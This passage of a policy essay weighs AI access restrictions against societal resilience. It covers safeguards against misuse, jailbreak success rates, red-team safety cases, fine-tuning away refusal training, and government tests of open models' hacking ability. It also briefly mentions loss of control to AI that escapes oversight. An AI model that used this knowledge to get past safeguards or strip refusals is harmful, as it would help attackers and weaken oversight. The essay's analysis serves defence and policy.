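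The controls would be much looser for open models. A developer that wants to publish restricted technology would get a nearly automatic licence, and anything already public would be exempt. As 荣 explains, the published versions of Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max would therefore be exempt despite having more than 2 trillion parameters, while the controls would cover the closed model ERNIE 5.0. Foreigners could also keep using restricted models through apps and online services.

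This is almost the opposite of what would protect against terrorists, since the developer of a closed model can still cut off a dangerous user. It makes more sense if Beijing mainly wants to stop foreign companies from buying technology that Chinese companies have kept private, while keeping the influence that comes from open releases. The ban on malicious-code technology could be an important exception, but it is unclear whether it would cover a general-purpose model that happens to be good at writing malware.

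In August, *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) judged that Beijing had not yet decided how to balance openness against control. Xi Jinping had called for both in a July speech. The draft leans towards openness, but the government could still change it after the public consultation, which ended on November 15. Companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies since the day the draft came out. Within a week, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and gone ahead with open releases, according to 玉渊谭天's *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, a commentary from an account linked to Chinese state media.

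## The case for releasing with stronger safeguards

A rule based on nationality, or a list of approved users, shuts out many harmless people to stop a few dangerous ones. A safeguard can in principle block dangerous requests without blocking harmless ones. The same public model can repair a hospital's code and refuse to write ransomware, and the hospital doesn't have to apply for access. If safeguards work, they burden society less than any other restriction on a model. A developer can also quickly change the safeguards on a model it hosts, as Anthropic did after the June jailbreak.

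No single safeguard has proved sufficient, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, so developers layer several so that one can catch what another misses. If three layers each stopped 90 percent of attempts and failed independently, one attempt in 1,000 would succeed. The true figure is probably higher, because a disguised request that gets past one layer may also get past the others.

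GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, published in August 2026, groups developers' safeguards into five practices: filtering the training data, post-training, monitoring, access control and evaluation before deployment.

### Filtering the training data

Developers can remove hazardous documents before pretraining, so that the model never learns from them. The main public test of this idea is *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues. They searched the training documents for suspicious terms, then used a small classifier to judge the documents that contained them. This added less than 1 percent to the computation needed for training. They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without the filter, and tested them on questions used as a proxy for knowledge of biological weapons. The models trained on filtered data scored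 much lower on these questions and did as well as the others on unrelated tests. Anthropic tested a similar filter that year, which reduced a model's above-chance accuracy on weapons questions by a third without significantly harming its other abilities.

O'Brien and colleagues also found the method's main weakness, which is that a filtered model could still use hazardous information it was given, for example through a search tool. This matters more now that models routinely search the web. A frontier model is also far better than a 6.9-billion-parameter one at reasoning from a paper it has just read, so the published results may overstate the protection that filtering would give today.

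Filtering training data also works better for removing knowledge than for removing skills. A classifier can recognise documents that contain facts about a pathogen, but the ability to find software flaws grows out of general programming ability, which a developer can't remove without ruining the product. Filtering removes the knowledge for every user, so a developer that wants to help vetted vaccine researchers has to train a second model for them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls for shared filters, which would at least spare smaller developers from building their own.

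### Post-training

A model that has only been pretrained will continue almost any text, including a recipe for nerve gas. In post-training, the developer trains it on examples of good behaviour, including refusals, and rewards it for similar answers. Refusal training adds no computation once the model is in use, and the model can consider the whole conversation when deciding whether to refuse.

The evidence on how well refusals hold up is discouraging. In late 2025, as the first section described, skilled attackers got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be about 7 percent. A safeguard can therefore stop 93 percent of attempts and still offer little protection against someone who can keep trying. Refusals depend on somebody noticing the failed attempts and closing the account. The *International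 AI Safety Report* found that a related kind of attack, prompt injection, which hides instructions in material the model reads, succeeded less often as 2025 went on.

A model that refuses dangerous requests still has the knowledge to answer them. Researchers have tried to remove this knowledge after training, which is called unlearning. Bengio and colleagues report that current unlearning methods can be fragile and can damage other abilities. Unlearning would be very useful if it worked, because a developer could apply it to a finished model without repeating an expensive training run.

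### Monitoring

Monitoring starts with classifiers that screen requests and answers in real time. The *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by the leading developers, also describes probes, which look for signs of misuse in the model's internal activity. Other systems review conversations afterwards and can detect patterns that aren't visible in any single request. When Anthropic suspects a violation, it may warn the user, slow down the account, or suspend it.

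The developer has to decide what a classifier should block. Anthropic published its categories for cybersecurity when it brought back Fable 5 in July.

| Category | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Writing exploits, authorised test attacks, finding flaws that other public models miss | Block |
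| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Fixing known flaws, reading logs, taking malware apart to study it | Allow, apart from mistakes |

Defenders regularly do some of the prohibited work too, such as testing whether an intruder could avoid detection. Anthropic blocks it because attackers gain far more from the help. It also blocks much of the low-risk work, because a classifier is never certain and the company leaves a "safety margin" in which it stops requests that are probably harmless. This margin is wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. Safeguards therefore preserve only some legitimate use in cybersecurity, and they may block much of an honest professional's work.

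Safeguards can be more precise where the harmful subject is narrower. In January 2025 Anthropic tested classifiers aimed mainly at chemical weapons on 10,000 artificial jailbreak attempts. The classifiers cut the share that succeeded from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. Refusals of ordinary requests rose by only 0.38 percentage points, although running the model took about 24 percent more computing. The company then invited the public to attack a demonstration version. After about 3,700 combined hours, four of 339 participants had got through all eight levels. Results like these are the best support for the idea that a safeguard can be strong with little inconvenience to honest users, but they also show that enough people with enough time will find a way in.

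The time and money needed to break a model's safeguards may therefore be a better measure than whether anyone succeeds. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, compares models by the cost of finding a universal jailbreak through random search. A high cost would deter a novice working alone. It is less reassuring once someone posts a jailbreak publicly, since others can then use it for free, and an inventive attacker may find one more cheaply than a random search would.

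### Access control

Access control lets a developer adjust its other safeguards to suit the user, as in the vetting schemes for cybersecurity described earlier. Anthropic runs a similar programme for the life sciences. There is little public evidence on how much misuse these checks prevent. They fail when someone takes over an approved account or an approved user turns out to be dishonest, so monitoring has to catch both cases.

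### Evaluation before deployment

A developer evaluates the model to learn how dangerous it is, and then evaluates the safeguards to learn whether they are strong enough for that danger, but neither evaluation blocks anything itself.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) shows how the second step could work for an imaginary AI assistant. Experts on weapons threats write a set of harmful requests that together represent the likely paths to a disaster. A red team, a group hired to act as attackers, then tries to get the assistant to fulfil them. The team must have at least the resources of a novice attacker. The developer records how many requests each member gets answered and how long it takes, and plots a curve of success against effort for each member. The developer can use these curves to estimate how much the safeguards would slow a real attacker, and put the estimate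 into a structured argument, called a safety case, that outsiders can check.

The strength of this argument depends on the quality of the red team and the list of requests. Outside testers found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5, but Amazon's researchers found a narrower one within days of the launch. A developer must also keep testing, because people share new techniques and the model gains new tools.

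After a failure, the developer and the government need a way to agree on how bad it is. Anthropic's draft scale for cyber jailbreaks runs from 0 to 4, with each level several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers may raise the calculated level but not lower it. Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that found the flaw just before then would have scored high, but one that found it today would score 0 because every scanner already detects it. In November the Frontier Model Forum proposed a common rating that works like the standard scores for software flaws, according to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026).

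### When the weights are public

A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer monitor how the model is used or control who uses it. It can still filter the training data, post-train the model and evaluate it before release, but all three measures have to work even against someone who can take their time altering the model.

People can deliberately remove a model's refusal training, as the first section described. Centre for Future Generations cites research showing that well-meaning users can also weaken it by accident when they train the model for a harmless purpose. Standard tests often miss the change.

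Some developers publish highly capable models that don't refuse harmful requests in the first place. On December 8, 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Mythos 5 in tests on simulated company networks. Kimi completed an attack on a small network in three of ten attempts, at a cost of about $42 per success, while Mythos succeeded in two of ten. Kimi refused none of the institute's cyber tasks, and the testers didn't have to jailbreak or modify it (Martin, 2026, *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*). The results show that Kimi was released without effective safeguards, but not that it could break into a well-protected company, because the simulated networks had no active defenders.

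Filtering the training data is more promising. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues attacked their filtered models by training them further on text about biological threats, for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, or roughly 2,000 books' worth. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as well as models with safeguards added after training, probably because further training easily uncovers knowledge that refusal training has only hidden, while an attacker has to teach a filtered model from the beginning.

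A serious gap remains, because one group with enough text and computing power could teach a model what the filter removed and publish the result for everyone else to download. O'Brien and colleagues also worked with small models and tested only biology. The question remained open in 2026, when the Singapore Consensus listed among its research priorities the durable removal of dangerous knowledge from open models and tests of whether someone could easily train it back in.

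Evaluations can account for such attacks. Before OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could by training it further on biology and hacking tasks. The resulting model still did worse than o3, a closed model that the company had already judged below its threshold for high risk. This is the right kind of test for an open model, because it measures what the model could become after release. But the developer can't undo a release, and later training methods and tools may make the same weights more capable.

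The Centre for Future Generations recommends tiered release, in which developers publish weights only once they have credible evidence that they can manage the risks. In Britain, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the lack of stronger safeguards for irreversible release among ten gaps in regulation. In biology, a developer could perhaps meet such a standard by filtering. In cybersecurity, no known method comes close to meeting it, so a rule that demanded equally strong protection from open and closed models would effectively ban developers from publishing the weights of the most capable models.

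### Requiring safeguards by law

*AI Security Leaderboard* points out that if one model refuses to help a terrorist, the terrorist can try another. The capable model with the weakest safeguards therefore limits how much good the safeguards on other models do. It also puts more careful developers at a disadvantage, because they pay for classifiers and lose customers who find the classifiers annoying. A legal minimum for safeguards would reduce both problems, at least among developers that the law can reach.

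*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned American policy proposal, shows what a fairly strict version might look like. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Energy Department's laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would have six months to draw up a hazard scale for AI and set the safeguards each level requires. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the agencies would test it against real incidents. Federal examiners would work inside the leading companies, as they do in large banks and nuclear power plants, with full access to facilities and models. They would check whether each model's safeguards match its hazard level and whether thieves could steal the model, but would have no say over content moderation or business decisions.

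The proposed scale is modeled on the Energy Department's categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle pathogens. Those scales work because the hazard changes slowly. The hazard from an AI model can rise when it gets a new tool, and the harm a jailbreak adds can fall to nothing when another company releases an equally capable model, as in the Log4Shell example. Agencies would have to reassess models continually, and six months is very little time to build a scale when the underlying tests are still uncertain. The embedded examiners look like the stronger half of the plan because they would see models before release, and also the risky internal use that public rules tend to miss.

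The proposal would also make companies liable for harm if they knowingly concealed serious risks or recklessly ignored warning signs. This liability would apply only to AI used in high-risk military and intelligence work, where legal protections written for traditional weapons can shield an AI company whose model fails.

State laws so far require much less. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and applies to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers will also have to publish frameworks, but they must report incidents within 72 hours and face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A similar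 Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits, which begin in 2028.

California and New York leave each developer to write its own framework. Their laws make it harder for a company to abandon its promises quietly, but they don't set how strong a filter has to be. Audits in Illinois should catch companies that ignore their own rules, though a company with weak rules could still pass by following them. Much also depends on enforcement, and *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that how California implements its law will affect AI policy elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

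Congress may replace this patchwork. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, but would also override state AI laws. Two days after that report, a coalition asked senators for binding government standards, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further, in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). Microsoft also wants government testing to be mandatory before release, though only for models at the true frontier. Mandatory testing seems to be the minimum for a law meant to guarantee protection, because without it the government has only the developer's word that the safeguards work.

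### Refusing a whole subject

Sometimes a developer decides it can't separate harmful requests from the rest and refuses them all. On December 8, 2026, Anthropic banned the use of Claude to develop new or improved ways of breaking widely used cryptography. Six days earlier, the US National Security Agency had urged organisations to move quickly to newer encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI then confirmed that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said of AI's growing mathematical skill that "our safeguards need to keep pace" (TechSpot, *Anthropic bans Claude from developing new ways to crack encryption*, 2026).

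*Anthropic bans Claude from developing new ways to break encryption* (Constantin, 2026) describes a ban that applies to attacks on today's standard algorithms and on the ones meant to replace them. The ban covers every customer, including the security professionals Anthropic has vetted. Customers may still add encryption to an app or look for bugs in encryption code. Classifiers enforce the ban on Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

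Vetting users gives little protection here if the model's answer later leaks, which is a good reason not to exempt them. A company can usually fix a bug in its own program within days, but a mathematical attack on a standard encryption algorithm works against everyone who uses it, and replacing the algorithm everywhere can take years. An attacker who has recorded encrypted messages can also read them later, even if their owners have since switched to a new algorithm.

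Anthropic expects the classifiers to affect fewer than 0.006 percent of Opus sessions, but the burden falls almost entirely on one small profession. The classifiers could affect nearly all the sessions of a researcher who studies how to break ciphers. Anthropic has also warned that they may block permitted work, such as designing new encryption or related mathematics like number theory. Users can report such mistakes.

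The loss could affect many people besides the researchers, because cryptographers trust an algorithm only after many people have tried and failed to break it. In 2022 Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven broke SIKE, a candidate for the new American encryption standards, in about an hour on a single processor core. If nobody had published that attack, governments and companies might have adopted a broken system. The developers' own unreleased models can presumably still do this kind of work, but outside researchers can no longer use Claude to test the replacements that the NSA wants everyone to adopt. The ban therefore makes most sense as an emergency measure while organisations move away from the weakened algorithms. If it became permanent, Anthropic would need to restore access for trusted cryptographers, perhaps on the condition that they report any attack privately before publishing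 it.

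## The case for preparing society instead of restricting AI

Anthropic's ban on code-breaking gains time, but replacing the weakened encryption provides the lasting protection. Some researchers think most policy on dangerous capabilities should work this way, because they expect the capabilities to spread whatever governments do. They would put most of the effort into limiting the damage attackers can do.

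Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who works at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington research group, made this case in 2025 in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She agrees with her opponents that AI may make it much easier to hack critical infrastructure or release a new pathogen, that some people will try, and that society can't yet reliably stop them. But she rejects their conclusion that only a strict nonproliferation regime can manage the danger. Her main example of that view is the plan by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang to control chips, weights and safeguards.

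### Frontier targets and fixed-capability targets

Toner's argument depends on two cost trends. The best model costs more to train every year, but once a developer reaches a given level of performance, the cost of matching it falls quickly. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-3, which took an estimated $4.6 million or more of computing to train in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the cost. If costs kept falling at that rate, a capability that took $100 million to create would cost $1 million after four years and $10,000 after eight.

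Toner therefore distinguishes two kinds of target. A policy with a frontier target deals with whichever models are the most capable at the time. For example, a government that wants to know how fast AI is advancing can watch the few developers with enormous computing clusters each year. A policy with a fixed-capability target deals with one level of ability, such as helping a novice engineer smallpox in a garage. More people can build a model that reaches that level every year, and the ability remains just as dangerous.

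To show how this affects enforcement, Toner imagines that advances in nuclear technology kept reducing the uranium needed for a small bomb. At first, inspectors could watch large stocks and enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to investigate anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Inspections would become more invasive and less effective. She thinks AI is developing in this way. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip only a couple of years later.

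Even so, she doesn't reject every tool in the Hendrycks plan. She considers chip export controls useless for stopping someone from stacking eight chips in a basement, but much more realistic for limiting how many organisations can build clusters of hundreds of thousands of chips. She also doubts that location checks and other chip features would work against terrorists, though they might help verify an agreement between the United States and China.

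Some people reply that the frontier is what matters for misuse too, because a defender with the newest model can beat an attacker with last year's. Toner thinks this approach can work in some cases, but treats it as one part of preparing society, not a reason to restrict access indefinitely.

The argument is strong against permanent restrictions but much weaker against temporary ones, because a rule meant to last two years doesn't have to keep working after costs fall a hundredfold.

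### The adaptation buffer

Toner herself supports some temporary restrictions because they lengthen what she calls the adaptation buffer, the time between when experts can clearly foresee a dangerous capability and when it is widely available. During that time, people can prepare for what attackers will soon be able to do.

Governments and companies can lengthen the buffer by delaying its end through limited, targeted nonproliferation. Toner approves of the usual pattern, in which developers keep frontier models private and comparable open models appear months or years later. Better forecasts can also lengthen the buffer by starting it earlier. For example, AI companies run trials to measure how much their models help people make bioweapons. In 2025 OpenAI reported that its Deep Research system was close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, and Toner concluded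 that the buffer for that capability had already begun.

She suggests using the time to train the operators of critical infrastructure, build the best models' abilities into ordinary security software, and plan how the economy would recover from a major cyberattack. In biology, she suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, expanding disease monitoring, stockpiling protective equipment, and developing drugs and vaccines that work against many pathogens. She calls these suggestions a sketch because she is not an expert in either field.

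Many of these measures don't involve AI at all. Helen Toner, in an interview on *The Cognitive Revolution* podcast (2025), mentions the FBI's ability to detect plots early. Where AI does help, she thinks the difficulty is often getting a simple, finished tool to people such as the operators of a water treatment plant, who may know little about AI. She considers it naive to assume that cybersecurity will be fine because AI will eventually favour defenders. A disaffected teenager can use a new model almost at once, while thousands of infrastructure operators have old code and complicated rules about when they can update it. She expects a "dangerous transition period" even if the defenders win in the end.

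Anthropic's Project Glasswing was an attempt to use an adaptation buffer. Finding flaws faster has not so far led to faster repairs, according to Aspen Digital's *beyond model restrictions*. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a call to action on AI-assisted attacks. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, takes the call to mean that the agencies no longer think anyone can confine powerful hacking capabilities to well-meaning users.

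### The price of extraordinary measures

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton University, also favour resilience, and they write more about how restrictions would affect government. Their *AI as Normal Technology*, published in April 2025, compares AI to earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity and the internet. The journalist Derek Thompson agreed with them about jobs, but argued that AI's dangers justify extraordinary regulation, including bans on selling some products. They replied in May 2026 with *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute.

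They describe three marks of an extraordinary intervention. It is precautionary, meaning it restricts an activity before anyone has shown that the activity is harmful. It limits the freedom of people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose product a criminal might misuse. And it bypasses the normal process of government, for example through an emergency declaration. A measure needs more justification the more of these marks it has.

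Officials issued the June order against Anthropic because of harm they feared, without public comment or interagency review, and the burden fell on the company and its customers. Kapoor and Narayanan object much less to voluntary testing before release, and they call chip export controls a modest intervention.

The test does not completely separate restrictions from resilience. A law requiring DNA suppliers to screen their orders is also precautionary and burdens companies that have done nothing wrong. But the burden is small, most customers would hardly notice it, and a legislature could pass the law in the usual way.

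Kapoor and Narayanan expect restrictions to escalate. They estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the frontier, so a government that seriously wanted to contain a capability would have to license new models, restrict open weights, and limit even paid online access. They ask supporters of restriction to say in advance where they would stop. They also worry about precedent, because AI won't be the last dual-use digital technology, and each new one could bring another permanent extension of government power.

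Governments have sometimes narrowed or dropped restrictions. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information on the internet. The version that passed applied only to people who knowingly aided a crime. The government also abandoned most of its encryption controls. But Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that society has accepted other extensions of power, such as the growth of FBI surveillance after terrorists began using dynamite. This history gives good reason to write limits into restrictions from the start, though it doesn't show that restrictions always escalate.

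### One barrier or many

The same essay calls nonproliferation brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. If someone discovered a much cheaper way to train models, nonproliferation could fail everywhere at once. The damage would be worse if governments had relied on it and neglected other defences.

Hendrycks and colleagues' plan has three barriers, but once a developer publishes a capable model without safeguards, none of them would do much to constrain its users. Resilience has weak points too, because an attacker can target the hospital that did least to defend itself. But when defences are separate, one failure does not bring down the rest.

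Kapoor and Narayanan point out that society has coped with "superhuman" cybersecurity tools before. Fuzzers, which feed programs huge numbers of unusual inputs to make them crash, have long found flaws at a scale no person could match. Although anyone can download them, they became mainly defensive tools, partly because a program's owners have better access to it than outsiders do. The transition to the internet age was still painful, and for a while 15-year-olds could knock major shopping sites offline. Kapoor and Narayanan think government help with security might have reduced the harm.

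The comparison with fuzzers is only partly reassuring, because a fuzzer only finds crashes and a person must do the rest of the attack, while current models can also write working exploits and carry out much of an intrusion. Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI to put poorly defended organisations at real risk. They want AI-assisted test attacks for schools, hospitals, power grids and small businesses, which lack the security staff of a technology company. They also want researchers to be paid for reporting flaws in a much wider range of systems than technology companies' own products.

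In biology, they would focus on what an attacker needs besides information. They propose better screening of synthetic biology orders, tracking access to dangerous materials, and using AI to judge which new compounds are risky. Trusted experts would also try to make dangerous compounds with AI's help, to find gaps in these defences. All of these measures would also be useful against an attacker who didn't use AI.

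In November 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan joined Rishi Bommasani to found a research organisation called STABL. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe resilience as the most neglected defence against AI risks and say it "must become central". The quadrant comes from a chart that sorts people by whether they take seriously AI's power to transform society and whether they take seriously the obstacles that slow its effects. Kapoor and colleagues think many AI executives, and some of the industry's fiercest critics, see only the power, while others see only the obstacles and try to protect existing institutions from change. Kapoor and colleagues want to take both seriously, and to reform institutions so that they can cope with AI.

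Institutional reform matters more to their position on security than it may seem. They expect AI to change the economy slowly because people and organisations will take time to adapt. But an attacker, as the May essay notes, doesn't have to wait for an organisation to adapt, while a hospital has to buy a defensive tool, test it and train its staff. Slow adaptation therefore protects workers from sudden disruption but leaves defenders exposed, unless someone speeds the defenders up.

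### Avoiding, defending against and remedying harm

To help find useful defences, Bernardi and colleagues divide the path from a capability to its worst effects into five steps: development, diffusion (the capability's spread), use, initial harm and impact. Measures at the first two steps change which capabilities exist and who has them. At the last three, society can avoid the harmful use, defend against it, or remedy its effects. They call these later measures adaptation, by analogy with climate policy, where governments cut emissions but also build for a warmer climate.

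They illustrate the steps with spear phishing, in which a criminal sends messages tailored to trick particular people. In their example, the criminal uses AI to write the messages to get an arms manufacturer's secrets.

| Step | What happens | What could be done |
|---|---|---|
| Development | A company builds a model that can write convincing messages | Train it to refuse harmful requests |
| Diffusion | The criminal gets access to the model | Release it in stages; cut off customers who break the rules |
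| Use | The criminal sends messages to the manufacturer's staff | Avoid: make staff contact details harder to find; punish offenders |
| Initial harm | The messages fool an employee, and the criminal gets into secret files | Defend: train staff; flag suspicious messages; let very few people open the files |
| Impact | The criminal sells the files to a foreign state, which copies a weapon | Remedy: keep false documents among the real ones; discourage experts from working for that state |

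The last three measures work equally well if the criminal used a downloaded model with its safeguards removed, or no AI at all. They also don't stop a student from using the same model to write a letter. But a company has to prepare them before the attack. Even the remedy works only if the company has already put false documents on its servers.

Society also has to keep finding such measures as AI changes. Bernardi and colleagues describe a cycle in which people forecast and assess a risk, choose responses, then implement them and measure whether they work. They admit that the last stage can be very slow. Society took decades to adopt measures against smoking after the harm was widely understood, and AI may create new problems faster than institutions can deal with the old ones.

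### When the defence may come too late

Toner acknowledges that adaptation may not be enough. If society had to deal with several new kinds of attack within a few years, along with economic disruption and geopolitical turmoil, she writes, "I don't particularly like our chances." Even one threat could do enormous damage if the buffer were too short. Someone might also find a technique that suddenly made models already in circulation much better at hacking, leaving hardly any buffer.

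In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, the AI Futures Project predicts that within 2 to 10 years AI will begin improving itself in a loop and overturn their assumptions about what it can't do. Kapoor and colleagues take this possibility seriously but think AI is much weaker at open-ended work than at tasks whose answers are easy to check. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that frontier agents had written. They plan to repeat the tests regularly, which is sensible because the results could soon be out of date.

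If progress is very fast, though, the cost of reaching any given capability will probably fall faster too, so restrictions on access will also have less time to work. The possibility of very fast progress is therefore a better argument for slowing development than for controlling who uses the results.

Society might not be able to respond quickly enough to some attacks, even without a sudden jump in AI capabilities. *Small models, big threats* (2026) argues that AI might make it much easier to design and release a bioweapon than to produce a vaccine and get it to the population. This could be true even if public institutions had far more computing power than the attacker. The extra computing power might speed up the design of a vaccine, but people would still have to test it, manufacture it and persuade the public to take it while the disease spread.

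This is the best objection to relying on resilience alone. Supporters can reply that vaccines are only one layer of defence. Screening DNA orders and controlling materials would work before an attack, and stockpiled masks would help against many airborne diseases even before anyone had identified the pathogen. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) similarly suggests targeting the physical supply chain when attackers could combine models with sensitive biological data. But these layers have to be in place before the attacker is ready. Where they aren't, and the harm would spread by itself, even a short delay could be very valuable.

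Loss of control is another gap in the case for preparation. Toner leaves it out of her argument because humanity has long experience with people misusing dangerous tools, but none with machines more capable than humans. Bernardi and colleagues are a little more hopeful about one form of it, in which institutions gradually hand important decisions to AI. They suggest limits on automation, requirements for human approval, and agencies with the power to remove harmful AI systems from important roles. These measures work only if people can still overrule the system, so they would do little against one that has already escaped.

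### Can governments build resilience?

Kapoor and Narayanan concede that resilience needs legislation, money, early-warning systems, and cooperation between agencies and thousands of local organisations. They write that the US federal government "isn't exactly well known for being competent at this set of tasks" and that its record so far is underwhelming. They could not point to concrete federal action even on measures that both camps support, such as transparency, audits and legal protection for safety researchers. In undated slides, Narayanan was more optimistic about society's preparation for catastrophic risks: "We have work to do but we're on track."

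Kapoor and Narayanan think the weakness of ordinary policymaking explains much of the appeal of restrictions. A president can restrict a company without waiting for Congress, and many people find it satisfying to put the burden on the companies that create the risk. Kapoor and Narayanan would rather repair ordinary policymaking, partly because society will also need it for future technologies.

That is a reasonable long-term aim, but it makes resilience compare less favourably with restrictions, because both should be judged by how governments really behave. A water company can't defend itself with a programme that Congress hasn't funded. On the other hand, a badly run government would probably run a licensing system badly too, and the June order was not carefully administered. Resilience also has a practical advantage, since state governments, companies and hospitals can each begin without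 a national plan. At the national level, the UK's AI Security Institute already has a programme on societal resilience that studies how people use AI in practice and the resulting risks, such as financial instability caused by autonomous agents.

### Where the two camps agree

The two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest. When Toner questions advocates of nonproliferation, she often finds that they expect it to last only a short time. They want to delay open releases of new capabilities by a year or two, stop China from stealing American models, and give defenders a head start. She says this isn't so different from her own view. She suspects that some of them are at least as worried about AI taking over as about terrorism, but talk about terrorists because it sounds more respectable. As a result, the public hears a case for permanent controls, which many of these advocates don't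 want.

Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restricting access to advanced models may help in the short run. Bernardi and colleagues recommend staged release to give society more time to adapt. Markus Anderljung, the senior author of their paper, also co-wrote the 2023 proposal on licensing frontier AI and the paper that named the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. The Centre for Future Generations, which recommends tiered release of weights, also calls for society to prepare, but to reinforce rules on release rather than replace them.

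The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* turns this common ground into a rule for release decisions. It weighs a model's capabilities, its likely attackers and the setting where people will use it against the harm that society can absorb. A model too dangerous to publish today could become acceptable once hospitals secure their networks and DNA suppliers screen every order. Publishing a model can also strengthen society's defences in ways that a closed service cannot, so the framework counts both the harm and the protection that a release could bring.

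Such a rule leaves open what should happen if the defences aren't ready in time. Someone who mainly fears a pandemic may want to extend the restriction until the defences are ready. Toner would oppose extending it indefinitely, because each extension would take away more freedom and stop fewer people. Kapoor and Narayanan would want to know who could end it, and would be especially wary if only the president could.

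## How long restrictions delay the spread

The value of extending a temporary restriction depends partly on how much time it gains. Some people think restrictions can keep a capability scarce for years. Others expect a delay of a few months, or almost none because a rival will soon publish an equally capable model. The best evidence comes from hacking, where testers can give open and closed models the same tasks and compare their release dates, and so far it suggests a delay of months.

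### The lag on hacking

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how far open models lag behind closed ones by matching a new open model with a closed one that performs about as well, then counting the months between their releases. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, used two kinds of test. In one, models had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as figuring out how a program works without its source code. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier.

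In the other test, models attacked The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI therefore put the lag at 4 to 7 months. It had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

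AISI has more confidence in the results from the short tasks, because it has only a few simulated networks. It also made no special effort to maximize the open models' performance, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

In July nobody knew whether open models would soon match the big jump in hacking ability that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. Moonshot's open model Kimi K3 had not matched it. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed a hacking test called The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models completed it in six or seven. The testers also gave the model 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. It failed to use any of them to run code of its own choosing, the most serious kind of exploit, whereas the best closed models did so for 20 of the flaws on average.

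### Kimi K3.1 Pro against Claude Mythos 5

Moonshot released an improved version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October and published its weights in November. It refused nothing in AISI's December 8 test, and each successful attack cost about $42. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared it with Anthropic's June model on three new simulated networks, all better protected than The Last Ones. Faisal's *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (2026) describes the conditions and results in detail.

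| Network | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Doing Life: a small company network with antivirus software; the model starts inside it | 3 full attacks in 10 attempts | 2 full attacks in 10 attempts |
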